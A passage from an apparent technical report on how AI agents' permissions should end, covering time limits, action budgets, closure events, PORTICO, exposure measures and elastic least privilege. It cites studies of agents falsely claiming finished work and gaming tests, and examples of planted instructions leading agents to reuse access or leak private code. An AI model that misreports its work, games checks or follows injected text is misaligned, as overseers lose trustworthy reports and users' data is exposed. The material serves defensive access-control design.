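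Spare actions have the same problem. If a team allows three pushes in case the first two need correction, and the agent's first push is correct, two pushes remain. A thief then has unlimited time to find and use the token if it never expires. Xu and colleagues give each record an expiry time as well as a budget, and Wei and Xiong's grants can include both.

Unused permissions accumulate if they have no expiry time. If five of the team's 100 daily runs end before the push, the agents will have 1,825 unused permissions to push after a year.

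## Ending access when the plan or a step is complete

A grant tied to completion ends when the work is over, even if the agent never used it. A trusted component outside the agent, such as the program that runs the tests, ends the grant by sending a signal called a closure event.

### Task-based authorization

Researchers proposed tying permissions to tasks long before AI agents existed. Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, based their model on paper forms. A sales clerk's signature on an order permits certain actions, and that permission should lapse when the signature is no longer valid. They expected that companies moving such procedures onto computers would switch permissions on too early or too late, and leave them on "long after the workflow tasks have terminated". To prevent this by hand, an administrator would have to follow the progress of every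 task in the company.

A traditional permission combines a subject, an object and an action, such as (build agent, repository, push). In symbols, the set of permissions is

P ⊆ S × O × A.

Thomas and Sandhu add two more elements:

P ⊆ S × O × A × U × AS.

U limits how often and how long the permission works, and AS identifies the authorization-step it belongs to. The build agent's permission becomes (build agent, repository, push, once, step 4 of this run). Each authorization-step has its own set of live permissions, shared with no other step, so when step 4 ends, no copy of its push permission can remain in step 5.

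An authorization-step becomes valid when someone with the right to approve it does so. It becomes invalid after its last permitted use or when someone revokes it. The system can also put it on hold, which suspends its permissions without ending them. Rules can connect steps too. Thomas and Sandhu use the symbol # for two states that must never occur at the same time. With the rule

editing valid # pushing valid,

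the build agent couldn't change the code while it had permission to push.

Thomas and Sandhu published the design while they were still building a prototype. They intended it for business procedures whose steps an organisation defines in advance, so the software could tell when a step ended. An agent writes its own plan, so the team has to decide what counts as the end of each step.

### Whole plan or single step

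A grant can end with the whole plan or with the step that needs it. The build plan uses five permissions and takes 25 minutes. If all five last for the whole plan, the agent holds

5 × 25 = 125

permission-minutes of access. If each lasts only for its own step, the total is

6 + 6 + 8 + 2 + 3 = 25.

The agent would probably still need to read the code while editing and testing it. Extending read access through those steps adds 14 permission-minutes, for a total of 39.

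Ending access when the plan is complete takes one closure event, which the developer can supply by closing the ticket. Ending it after each step takes five, and the issuer has to know which step the agent is on. Del Rosario and colleagues describe planners that help with this by producing a structured list in which each step names the tool it requires, so an issuer could prepare a grant for each step without interpreting prose. The list doesn't show when a step is finished, so the issuer needs a separate signal for that.

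| Step | Possible closure event | Who or what observes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the repository | The agent asks to start editing | The issuer |
| 2. Edit two files | The tests pass | The test runner |
| 3. Run tests | The test program exits after a pass | The test runner |
| 4. Push a branch | The new branch appears | The code-hosting service |
| 5. Deploy to staging | Staging runs the new version | The deployment service |

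Pushing and deploying change something outside the agent, so another system can confirm when they are done. Reading changes nothing outside the agent, so only the agent can say when it has read enough. A signal that ends access must also mean that the work is finished, not just that a request was accepted. If the deployment service closes the grant when it queues a deployment, the deployment will run after access has ended (see "Actions that take effect after permission has ended").

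### Who declares the work finished

Recent experiments show that agents' messages saying they have finished are unreliable, even when nobody is attacking the agent. This is a problem for the simplest way to end access, which would be to withdraw it when the agent sends such a message.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models review tasks such as auditing a billing service's code or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for each model to take in all at once, and the instructions did not pressure the agents to mislead. They compared each final report with the agent's tool-call record, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

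By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those runs, the agent either reported a complete review or did not mention the unread files. Agents that made these false claims missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

Agents also misreport changes they were supposed to make. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined failed runs in simulated customer service. In nearly half of the failures on airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed an action, such as a refund, that the database did not show. In AppWorld, a test in which agents use email, payment and shopping apps, older models recorded "success" in 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed runs Advani analysed.

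A second model that reads the transcript is not much more reliable at judging whether the work is done. Advani tested five models as judges, with several kinds of instructions, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65 on the customer-service runs, even when given the full task specification. The judges tended to take a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done.

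On telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could independently check the state of the system, agents falsely claimed success in only 3 percent of failures. The difference suggests that outside checks help, though Advani notes that more settings of this kind are needed to show that the checks caused it.

The harm from a false "done" message depends on how the issuer uses it. If the message only closes the agent's current grant, the agent loses access it still needs and the work stops. But if it also opens the next grant, an agent that wrongly reports that its tests passed gains permission to push code. A "still working" message is dangerous if the issuer relies on it to keep a grant open, because a planted instruction could make the agent repeat it indefinitely. Under Zhang and Zhang's lease rules, described in the previous section, an agent can give up permissions at any time but needs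 evidence to gain more.

### PORTICO: closing grants on trusted events

Santos-Grueiro built PORTICO, which ends temporary grants when closure events occur, regardless of what the agent claims. It is a reference monitor, a component that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call. Its rules come from a task contract, a file written before the run. In the main example, a coding agent has to add a timeout setting to a source file that handles requests and carry it over to another that converts data for storage or sending.

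| Part of the contract | In the timeout task |
|---|---|
| Initial permissions | Read and write the request file and its test, and run that test |
| Grant rules | On request, read and write the conversion file and read its test |
| Closure rules | End that grant when the tests pass, the subgoal is complete or the phase ends |
| Deny rules | Never read the packaging notes, change the list of required packages or use the network |

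A run then goes as follows:

1. The agent tries to read the packaging notes, and PORTICO refuses.
2. The agent asks for the conversion file. The request matches a grant rule, so PORTICO opens a grant and creates handles, which are references that the agent must use to reach the file.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handles.
4. PORTICO runs the tests, and they pass. It closes the grant and removes the handles from the list of tools that the agent sees.
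5. The agent tries an old handle again. PORTICO finds that it is stale and refuses the call.

A handle is a label such as "g0001:r1" that PORTICO looks up in its own records. Each one works for a single task, file, type of access and period. The agent may still remember the file's name after the grant closes, but the name alone gives it no access. PORTICO allows a call only if

not forbidden ∧ right phase ∧ (initial permission ∨ live grant).

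PORTICO distinguishes events by where they come from.

| Event | Source | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| A reason for needing access | Text from the agent | Nothing |
| A request for access | A structured request from the agent | Select a grant rule that already exists |
| A test result | A program that PORTICO started | Close a grant |
| A new subgoal or phase | The software that coordinates the task | Close a grant |
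| Approval or revocation | A person who has logged in | Open or close a grant |
| "Subgoal complete" | Text from the agent | Nothing |

The planner, the model that chooses the calls, also can't reopen a closed grant through the text it writes. Otherwise the agent could request access again under the same grant rule each time a grant closed. A new grant for the same file requires a new trusted event, such as a person's approval or a new phase of the task.

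Santos-Grueiro measured the effect of closure by comparing PORTICO with a version that never revokes access. Both started with the same permissions and opened the same grants at the same turns. In ten runs of each, the agent tried to reread a file after finishing the work that required it. PORTICO rejected the read in all ten runs, and the other version allowed it in all ten. The agent completed its task in every run.

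A separate test used fixed scripts instead of a model. In six cases, the script obtained write access, used it once, and tried to write again after closure. PORTICO let through none of the six forbidden writes, and the comparator let through all six. The results were the same in six further cases in which an open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, received a planted instruction to reuse its access. Those cases covered changes to files and the project's version history, and requests to outside servers.

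These clean results are unsurprising because the comparator was built to keep its grants, so it had to accept the old handles. The tests show that PORTICO's closure works as intended, but not how often an agent would misuse lingering access in ordinary work.

Refusing expired handles mattered more than hiding them from the agent. Another comparison system showed the agent a broad list of actions throughout but checked each call against PORTICO's rules, and it also blocked every stale write. Over 20 runs, the agent made 84 forbidden proposals with the broad list and 67 with PORTICO's shorter one. In a different set of eight runs, it made more forbidden proposals with the shorter list (48) than with the broad one (39).

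Agents complete fewer tasks under PORTICO's strict rules. On controlled repair tasks, agents with only the initial permissions succeeded 21 percent of the time. Allowing them to request grants raised this to 87 percent, compared with 97 percent for a fixed list of broader permissions. The gap was wider in a supplementary test on real open-source projects, where PORTICO completed 31 of 42 combinations of task and model and the version that doesn't revoke grants completed all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too early or offered no trusted way to reopen it, and some models didn't request a new grant when they needed one.

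A team whose agent failed 11 of every 42 tasks because of closure would soon be tempted to turn it off. These failures are visible because the agent stops before finishing the work, whereas lingering access goes unnoticed until something misuses it.

Somebody also has to write the contracts, and PORTICO enforces a contract even if it contains mistakes. Eight templates covered all 70 tasks in one audit, so contracts for similar work can share a structure. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long people take to write or review contracts. Software could instead derive the permissions from the task's description (see "Standing privileges and just-in-time elevation"), but the contract would still need closure rules.

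### Measuring unused access step by step

PORTICO's tests count forbidden actions. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, measure the access itself, including access that nothing has misused yet. Let Aₜ be the set of permissions the agent could use at step t, and Pₜ the set that the step requires. The exposure of a workflow is the number of unnecessary permissions, added up over its steps:

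exposure = Σ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|.

Yu and colleagues use an example task with three steps: reading a file, configuring a service and sending a message. Each step needs one permission. A whole-task grant gives the agent all three permissions at the start. With accumulating grants, the agent receives each permission when it first needs it and keeps them all. With per-step grants, each new permission replaces the previous one.

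| Step | Needed | Whole-task grant | Accumulating grants | Per-step grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | r | r, c, m: 2 unnecessary | r: 0 | r: 0 |
| Configure | c | r, c, m: 2 unnecessary | r, c: 1 unnecessary | c: 0 |
| Message | m | r, c, m: 2 unnecessary | r, c, m: 2 unnecessary | m: 0 |
| Exposure | | 6 | 3 | 0 |

Half of the whole-task total of 6 comes from permissions granted too early: c and m during the first step, and m during the second. The other half comes from permissions kept too long: r during the second step, and r and c during the third. Accumulating grants remove only the early half. Under both methods, the agent still has three permissions after the task ends.

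Clients that follow the Model Context Protocol's advice to request new permissions together with earlier ones end up with accumulating grants.

If each of a plan's n steps needs a different permission, the exposure is n(n − 1) when every permission is granted for the whole task, and half that when permissions accumulate step by step. For the five-step build plan, those figures would be 20 and 10. Exposure grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so ending each grant when its step is complete helps most in long plans.

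Yu and colleagues then replayed 12 workflows of four to seven steps each in file storage, communication and cloud computing. They compared the same three methods with full access, which gave the agent every permission listed for the workflow's domain.

| Method | Mean exposure | Part from access kept after its last use |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 117.33 | 13 |
| Whole-task grant | 26 | 13 |
| Accumulating grants | 13 | 13 |
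| Per-step grants | 0 | 0 |

Limiting access to what the task needs lowered the mean by 91.33, and delaying each grant until the permission was first used lowered it by another 13. Only revocation removed the access that remained after a permission's last use. The figure for full access depends on how many unneeded permissions Yu and colleagues listed for each domain, so it is weak evidence about real systems. The means of 26 and 13 follow from the formulas for an even mix of four-, five-, six- and seven-step plans. The replay therefore checks the arithmetic and the software, and involves no decisions by an agent.

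A small test did use a model, Qwen2 7B, which is small and by now old. It had to read an email, draft a reply, send it and archive the original in a simulated mailbox. After the approved reply had gone out, a fake delivery receipt contained an instruction to send another message to an outside address. The model tried to send this second message in all 12 episodes that included the fake receipt. The message went out in all 9 episodes under the three methods that kept the send permission, and in none of the 3 episodes under per-step grants. The model completed the four required steps in every episode.

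The three repetitions under each method produced the same sequence of actions, so they amount to about one observation per method. The test shows that an expired permission can stop an attack that the model fails to resist, but not how often this would happen with other models or attacks.

The zeros for per-step grants also depend on information that no real issuer has. Yu and colleagues wrote each workflow backwards from its end state and labelled every step with the one permission it needed. The per-step method received those labels in advance. It also had each step's start and end, and it made no mistakes. Yu and colleagues call it an upper bound, not a system that a company could install. Their workflows also had no retries or branches, and no later step needed an earlier permission again.

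### A step that must be repeated

Thomas and Sandhu's 1993 paper *Towards a task-based paradigm for flexible and adaptable access control* listed the handling of failed steps among the open questions. In the build plan, the obvious failure is in the tests at minute 20. The agent must then edit the files again, but it can't if its write access ended with the editing step at minute 12.

The hold state in the 1997 design fits this case. When the agent starts the tests, the issuer puts write access on hold. It reinstates access if the tests fail and ends it permanently if they pass. The test runner supplies the signal each time, so the issuer doesn't need to rely on the agent's own report. When a grant closes too soon, Santos-Grueiro likewise recommends adding a trusted event that can renew access, or dividing the work differently, and advises against widening access for the whole task.

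An agent could keep its write access alive by failing the tests repeatedly, either because it is stuck or because it is following a planted instruction. The team can limit reinstatements to, say, three before a person has to review the case. The access covers only the two files in the agent's local copy, so a fourth attempt would mostly waste time rather than do damage.

### A plan revised halfway

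Suppose the agent discovers at minute 10 that it must change a third file. The developer approves the change, and the issuer must decide how much of her original approval to keep. Keeping all of it could let the agent act on permission that no longer fits the plan, but if the issuer cancels it all, she has to approve unchanged steps again.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, propose cancelling only what depends on the change. (Their "closure" is the set of things that a decision depends on, not the end of a grant.) They record each approval and each fact in a graph, with arrows to whatever relies on it. If Δ is the set of items that change directly, the items that the system must check again are

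I = Δ ∪ {everything reachable from Δ}.

In one example, an agent is booking flights for two passengers when the user changes the second passenger's date. The system discards that passenger's chosen flight and keeps the approval for the first passenger. If the new flight costs $120 and the user had set a limit of $100, the system asks the user only about the extra $20.

For the build plan, the arrows might run from the list of files to the edits, then to the test result, the push and the deployment. Adding a third file affects all of these but not read access, so the old test result is no longer enough to allow a push. If the developer instead chose a different staging server, only the deployment would need new approval.

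Wang and colleagues tested several methods on recorded actions after changing the user's permissions or the facts behind them. Each method could get answers about at most four missing requirements per case.

| Method | Cases completed safely | Cases with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the old approval | 25.0% | 702 |
| Cancel every approval | 37.5% | 0 |
| Cancel what changed, ask about everything missing | 69.4% | 0 |
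| Cancel what changed, ask only what is necessary | 91.7% | 0 |

Cancelling every approval was safe, but it used up the user's four answers on questions they had already settled. With 16 answers, cancelling every approval completed 79.2 percent of cases, while the selective method needed only eight answers to complete all of them. People who are tired of prompts have a similar limit on how many they will answer, though nobody knows what it is.

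The method also reduced the number of tasks with an unsafe change from 75 to 8 in a set of 492 simulated customer-service tasks. But it relies on developers to record dependencies correctly. If they forget to record that the test result depends on the edits, the agent can push untested code with an approval that looks current.

### A task that never finishes

A closure event may never happen because the tests keep failing, the agent's software hangs, or the developer forgets to close the ticket. The grant then lasts until somebody notices, like the standing privilege it was meant to replace. Vague goals such as "keep the build healthy" have the same effect, because no event could complete them.

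PORTICO treats the end of a run as a closure event, which covers an agent that gives up or crashes cleanly. A program that hangs neither ends nor makes progress, so its access needs a deadline. Thomas and Sandhu give every authorization-step a period of validity, just as a signature on paper carries authority only for a limited time.

IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), an early proposal for agent access, limits access tokens to an hour and combines them with a record of the task. A token can refer to a "mission", a plan that someone has approved. The reference contains the approver's web address and a fingerprint computed from the plan's text, so a token issued for one version of the plan doesn't match another. *Mission Architecture on AAuth* describes the aim as a governed record of authority that persists from one token to the next.

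A stuck agent could keep renewing its token every hour, so the plan needs its own final deadline. A team whose builds take 25 minutes might close any plan still open after two hours and tell the developer what was left undone.

### A recurring job

Suppose an agent updates a project's third-party libraries every night. If the plan is "update the libraries nightly", it is never complete, so the agent's write access to the repository becomes permanent. The team can avoid this by treating each night's run as a separate task. The scheduler then grants write access when the run starts and withdraws it when the run ends. If a run takes ten minutes, the agent has access for about 61 hours a year instead of 8,760.

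In Thomas and Sandhu's design, each run has its own authorization-steps with their own permissions, so Tuesday's agent couldn't use a permission left over from Monday. The approval of the schedule is still a standing right, because nobody reviews the plan each night. An attacker who can change the schedule or the job's instructions will receive a new grant every evening. The agent must therefore have no access to the scheduler, and the schedule should have an end date, perhaps three months away, when someone has to confirm that the project still needs the job.

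### Tests that pass for the wrong reason

PORTICO accepts a test result because it starts the test program itself, which prevents the agent from inventing a result. But the agent wrote the code being tested, and it may be able to change the tests too. It could get a real pass by deleting the failing test, or by writing code that returns the expected answer only for the test's inputs.

Agents sometimes cheat in this way. Smyth and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, a benchmark designed to detect agents that exploit their tests, and reports from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of more cheating on its hardest tasks. Checking the final result can also miss broken procedures. Advani cites a study of customer-service agents by Cao and colleagues in which 27 to 78 percent of apparent successes violated a required procedure.

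File permissions can stop an agent from passing a test by editing it. In Santos-Grueiro's sample contract, the agent can read the conversion file's test but can't change it. It can edit the request file's test, so a pass there is weaker evidence that the work is complete. The build team could run the original tests on a clean copy of the agent's code and keep a few tests where the agent can't read them.

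A false pass does little harm if it only ends the agent's write access, since the agent loses a permission and the bug remains. It is more dangerous if it gives the agent push access, and more dangerous still if it lets the agent deploy to the live service. The team could let an ordinary pass end write access and allow a push to a new branch, where the developer can read the change before anyone uses it. Deployment to the live service should also require the developer's approval.

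## Choosing and combining end conditions

Time limits, action budgets and completion signals fail in different situations. Suppose the team can give the build agent push access for ten minutes, for one push, or until the code-hosting service reports a new branch. The table compares these grants in six difficult cases.

| Case | Ten minutes | One push | Until a new branch appears |
|---|---|---|---|
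| A hijacked agent acts fast | Fails: time for 12,000 calls | Holds: one push at most | Fails if the agent changes only old branches |
| The agent waits overnight for an answer | Safe, but ends too early | Fails: open for 15 hours | Fails: open for 15 hours |
| The agent falsely reports that it has pushed | Holds | Fails: the push stays unused | Fails: no branch appears |
| The controller crashes | Holds | Fails: the push stays unused | Fails: no branch appears |
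| The agent retries the push | Fails: allows a second push | Fails if the first push was lost | Holds, unless the first push is only delayed |
| The developer drops the push from the plan | Fails for up to ten minutes | Fails: open indefinitely | Fails: open indefinitely |

The figure of 12,000 assumes 20 calls a second, the rate of South's advertising agent. The budget stops a hijacked agent after one push, though that push may still do harm. The completion signal stops the agent only if it creates a new branch, so an attacker can avoid triggering the signal by making the agent overwrite existing branches.

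In the overnight case, the agent asks at 6 p.m. what to call the branch, and the developer answers at 9 a.m. The ten-minute grant has expired by then, so the agent needs a new one. That is inconvenient, but the other two grants leave push access open all night, as would a time limit long enough to avoid the interruption.

If the issuer relies on a false report from the agent, it may open the next grant too soon, as the previous section explained. If it instead waits for the code-hosting service to show the branch, push access stays open because the agent has already stopped working and the branch never appears.

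The controller is the software that runs the agent and tracks its steps. If it crashes before the push, neither the budget nor the completion signal ends the grant. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) describes two protections: short-lived credentials, and credentials that last only while the controller keeps sending a "heartbeat", a regular signal that it is still running. As with automatic renewal, a stuck controller can keep sending heartbeats, so the grant still needs a fixed deadline.

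Completion works best for the retry. If the agent pushes and receives no reply, it should try again only if the first push failed, and checking whether the branch exists usually shows whether it did. The time limit would allow a second push even if the first had succeeded. The budget would block a retry even if the first request never arrived, unless the issuer can confirm this and restore the unused push.

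None of the three grants ends when the developer drops the push from the plan. The time limit only restricts how long the unneeded permission lasts, so the issuer has to treat the change of plan as a reason to end the grant.

### The earliest limit ends the grant

Since each condition covers cases that another misses, the team can use all three and end the grant at whichever limit comes first:

end of grant = min(deadline, last permitted action, closure event).

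The build agent's push access would then end after ten minutes, after one push, when the branch appears, or when the developer changes the plan, whichever comes first. In an ordinary run, the push ends the grant after about two minutes. The ten-minute deadline takes effect only if the agent waits, crashes or stops without pushing.

This rule needs a second one about renewal. As in Santos-Grueiro's design, only a trusted event can renew a grant, not the agent's own request. In the overnight case, the trusted event is the developer's answer at 9 a.m.

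Renewal should extend only the limit that ran out. If the agent has already pushed and needs more time to check the result, the issuer can give it another ten minutes of read access without allowing another push. The issuer therefore has to record more than an expiry date. Surapani and colleagues list the token's lifetime, the task's lifetime, the time of approval, the last policy check, the state of the workflow, the number of executions and whether anyone has revoked the grant. They point out that a call may be valid as a task's first step but invalid as its fiftieth.

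Every additional limit is another way to stop legitimate work. If each of the three limits wrongly stopped 5 percent of runs, independently of the others, together they would stop

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3 percent.

The team's 100 daily runs would then have about 14 interruptions instead of 5.

### What current agent products offer

Current products mostly let users approve an action once, for a session or always. These choices correspond to different end conditions.

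| Choice | When the approval ends | End condition |
|---|---|---|
| Once | After the action | An action budget of one |
| For the session | When the session closes | An event that may have nothing to do with the task |
| Always | When somebody removes the rule | None, so it is a standing privilege |

"Once" avoids the main weakness of an action budget because the action is already waiting when the user approves it, so no unused permission remains for later. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, "once" is the default in Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, when an agent wants to run a terminal command, fetch a web page or open a file.

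A session can last much longer than a task. A developer might fix the build in the morning and use the same session for something else in the afternoon, with the morning's approvals still in force. Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the command line, limits these approvals to the running session. Users have to grant them again after closing and resuming a session, but not when they start another task in the same one.

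An "always" approval lasts until somebody removes it. In Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, it survives a restart. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes an approved command to a file of rules so that future runs don't prompt for it. These products can still limit what a permanent approval covers. Microsoft lets users restrict one to a command prefix, a website's host or a file, and treats reading and editing as separate permissions. Anthropic's Claude Code offers approvals that last beyond one action only when its prompt can show everything they would allow. These restrictions reduce the damage an approval can do but don't make it expire.

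Two products come closer to ending access when the plan ends. One is Claude in Chrome, a browser agent. In its older side panel, the user approves a plan that lists the websites the agent may use. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says the agent must ask before it uses any other site or departs from the plan. This limits access to what the plan covers, but doesn't tie it to a trusted signal that the plan is complete. The newer panel has no such plan and asks the user to allow either one action or everything on a website.

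Visual Studio Code's Autopilot mode approves every tool call and continues until the agent decides that the task is complete. In an experimental version, a second, smaller model makes that decision. Both rely on a model to judge whether the work is done, which Advani found unreliable in customer-service tests. Neither version ends an approval after a fixed period or when an outside system confirms the result.

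### The cost of asking again

The main objection to strict limits is that users who get tired of the prompts may choose "always" to stop them. A team that shortened its grants from one hour to ten minutes could then end up with permanent ones.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving agents. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave users too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to trouble.

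OpenAI saw similar behaviour among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. Python can run almost any program, so that rule removes most of the restriction. One user had permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no approval checks.

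Repeated approval is also poor evidence that a user wants a permanent rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. A product that created an "always" rule after ten approvals in a row could therefore give an agent permanent permission that a tired user did not mean to grant.

One reply is that most limits don't need a person. The developer approves the build plan once, and outside systems can supply most of the closure events. In the overnight case she answers the agent's question, and in the last case she changes the plan herself, so the issuer can use actions she was already taking as the trusted events. A new prompt is necessary only when no outside system can supply the evidence, such as when nobody can tell whether a push succeeded.

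Zhou and Zhang add that several tool calls may carry out one decision. They suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, and grouping related operations into one clearly limited request. For instance, if the agent needs two more minutes to finish an approved push, the issuer could check that the plan, branch and code are unchanged, then extend the deadline without asking for approval again.

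When a prompt is necessary, it should help the user decide. Surapani and colleagues suggest showing the operation, its target and inputs, and the sources that influenced it, and letting the user narrow the request or edit its inputs rather than only allow or deny it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) organises permissions around consequences such as spending, sending and deleting, which may mean more to users than the text of a command.

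Trębacz and colleagues instead had a second model review requests to act outside the sandbox. In their illustration of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer approach after four of the denials and asked a person after the other three. Without the reviewer, all 720 would have interrupted someone. Across its internal use, OpenAI found that sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often.

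In tests with synthetic examples, the reviewer correctly denied 99.3 percent of prompt-injection cases and 90.3 percent of cases in which an agent went too far on its own. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead it and warn against treating it as a guarantee. A team could let such a model renew read access or permission to run tests. Relying on it to renew access to the live service is riskier, because one mistaken approval could do lasting damage.

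Teams can also reduce approval prompts by adjusting what the agent may do without asking. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises allowing specific commands, such as a project's test command, instead of everything that begins with "python". This works for routine tasks, but an agent investigating an unfamiliar fault will still need access nobody anticipated, so strict limits will interrupt it more often.

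### Elastic least privilege

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose letting an agent obtain extra access without a prompt, but charging it for the time it holds that access. An independent issuer records the charges, and the agent can see the charge for each option before it chooses a tool.

The design sets three boundaries on an agent's access:

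- The baseline is the small set of permissions that the agent always has, at no charge.
- The envelope is the most that its owner will let it obtain without a change of policy.
- The ceiling is a set of actions and combinations that the organisation forbids at any price.

In their example, a user maintains a public repository, A, contributes to another public repository, D, and owns 48 private ones. The agent's baseline lets it read issues, or problem reports, on A and D. The envelope lets it read and write code in all 50 repositories and submit pull requests, which propose changes to a project. The ceiling forbids deletion and administrative changes.

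The ceiling also limits a session to any two of three properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something outside. A property still counts after the access that introduced it ends, because the agent may remember what it read. For example, an agent that has been exposed to untrusted input during the session can't read a private file, give up access to it and then publish the contents.

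Each permission has a power, which could be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. Extra access comes as a lease, whose maximum length is

maximum lease = L / power.

If L is 60 minutes, the agent can hold read access for 60 minutes and write access for 20. It can also release either early, which stops the charge immediately.

The agent pays from a budget that refills over time. Its cost per minute is

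cost = s × Σ (h × power),

summed over the extra permissions it holds. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. If a fraction φ of the combination is already present, then

s = 1 / (1 − φ).

The value of s is 1.5 with one of the three properties and 3 with two. The issuer refuses to grant a third. The multiplier h starts at 1 and increases when the agent has made many recent requests, including refused ones, so requests made in a burst soon count for more.

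Access that the agent holds but isn't using counts against this budget, but not against an action budget. When this budget reaches zero, the issuer withdraws all the extra access. If a new request is within the envelope and ceiling but exceeds the remaining budget, the issuer asks the owner, who can approve additional credit for that purpose.

### The exposure bound

Elastic least privilege limits an agent's total exposure (severity × minutes), with power as the measure of severity. Let e(t) be the total power of the extra permissions at time t, b the budget at the start, r the refill rate and Δ any additional credit from the owner. Then

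∫ e(t) dt ≤ b + r × (length of the period) + Δ.

The bound holds because s and h are never below 1. Each minute of access therefore costs at least its power, and the agent can't spend more than the budget contains. With the example's full budget of 600 units and refill rate of 5 units a minute, the limit for one hour is

600 + 5 × 60 = 900.

That would equal write access to five repositories for the whole hour. The actual exposure would be lower, because s is at least 1.5 in the example.

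The bound doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but Parkinson and colleagues make four assumptions about the system around it:

- Every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer.
- The baseline itself complies with the ceiling.
- The labels for untrusted input, sensitive data and outside channels are correct.
- Credentials expire with their leases, and the issuer can revoke them within a known delay.

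Parkinson and colleagues consider complete coverage the most demanding assumption. If a tool has its own forgotten token, the issuer can't charge for it or withdraw it. Expiry also needs extra work in existing systems. GitHub's installation tokens last an hour, so a 20-minute write lease would require early revocation or a gateway. Any access during a revocation delay adds to the exposure.

Even when all four assumptions hold, the bound limits access rather than harm. An agent can disclose a secret in seconds, using very little of its budget. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that irreversible actions require approval for each use or fall under the ceiling.

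### A build fix and an attack

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the design with a short simulation that involved no real agent. They chose its numbers to make the behaviour visible.

At minute 40, the user asks the agent to fix a failing build in repository A. The agent gets read access to find the fault. Six minutes later it adds write access, and at minute 52 it pushes the fix and gives up both permissions.

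| Minutes | Access to A | Cost per minute | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40–46 | Read | 1.5 | 9 |
| 46–52 | Read and write | 14 | 84 |
| 40–52 | | | 93 |

Requesting both permissions at the start and keeping them for 20 minutes would have added up to 240 units, at 12 a minute. Releasing both eight minutes early, at minute 52, would have reduced the total to 12 × 12 = 144 units. Early release therefore accounts for most of the saving, at 96 units, and waiting to request write access saves another 51.

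In the second example, the agent is summarising issues on D at minute 90 when it reads a planted instruction to gather the user's private code and make it public. Two minutes later, it starts requesting read access to the private repositories, one each minute. By the eighth request, its cost has risen from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute.

At minute 96, the agent tries to open a pull request on D, which would let it publish the code. The session already combines untrusted input with private data, so the ceiling forbids the outside channel and the issuer refuses the request. The budget would not have stopped the leak, because almost all of it was still unspent.

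The budget does limit how much private code the agent can reach. At minute 100, it can't cover a ninth repository. The issuer combines that request and the next 21 into one question for the owner, who sees that an agent meant to be summarising issues is asking for 22 private repositories. The owner doesn't answer. Just after minute 110, the budget runs out and the issuer withdraws all eight read permissions, each of which has lasted 11 to 18 minutes. At minute 125, the agent's second attempt to open a pull request also fails, because the session still counts as having seen private data.

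The ceiling can block legitimate work for the same reason. A user who wants to move private code into a public project needs an exception or a trusted way to transfer it. An attacker can also make the agent use its budget on useless requests, which leaves less for real work.

Nobody yet knows whether agents would choose cheaper plans if they could see the prices. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose a more privileged tool than necessary more than 30 percent of the time. This gives some reason to doubt that agents will limit their use of privilege without encouragement. Parkinson and colleagues propose comparing agents that receive no price information, an instruction to use little privilege, visible prices alone, or visible prices with an enforced budget.

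The design also lacks a trusted completion signal. Reading A's code uses 1.5 units of the budget a minute, while the budget refills at 5 units a minute, so an agent could request a new read lease every hour and keep access until its session ends. Write access uses at least 9 units a minute, which would exhaust a full budget within 150 minutes. A team using these settings would still need a closure event to end read access when the build is fixed.

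If an agent requests the same permission in many tasks, the issuer can suggest adding it to the baseline, and the owner decides. Parkinson and colleagues treat repeated use as evidence that the agent needs the permission, but not as evidence that permanent access is safe. The issuer also proposes removing baseline permissions that the agent no longer uses.

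## Revocation and credentials left behind

Revocation ends a grant before its end condition is met. The developer may need it if she drops the push from the build plan while the agent still has minutes or actions left on its push grant. She may also need it if the agent starts following a planted instruction, a thief copies the agent's token, or the company stops using the agent.

### Four ways to cut off an agent

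People may say they have "revoked" an agent's access after doing any one of four things, each of which can leave some access in place.

| Act | What it stops | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the grant | New and renewed credentials for this job | Tokens that services accept without asking the issuer |
| Invalidating one token | That token, at every service that learns of the change | The refresh token and other tokens for the same grant |
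| Deleting the agent's account | Future logins under that name | Unexpired tokens, and any key the agent borrowed from a person |
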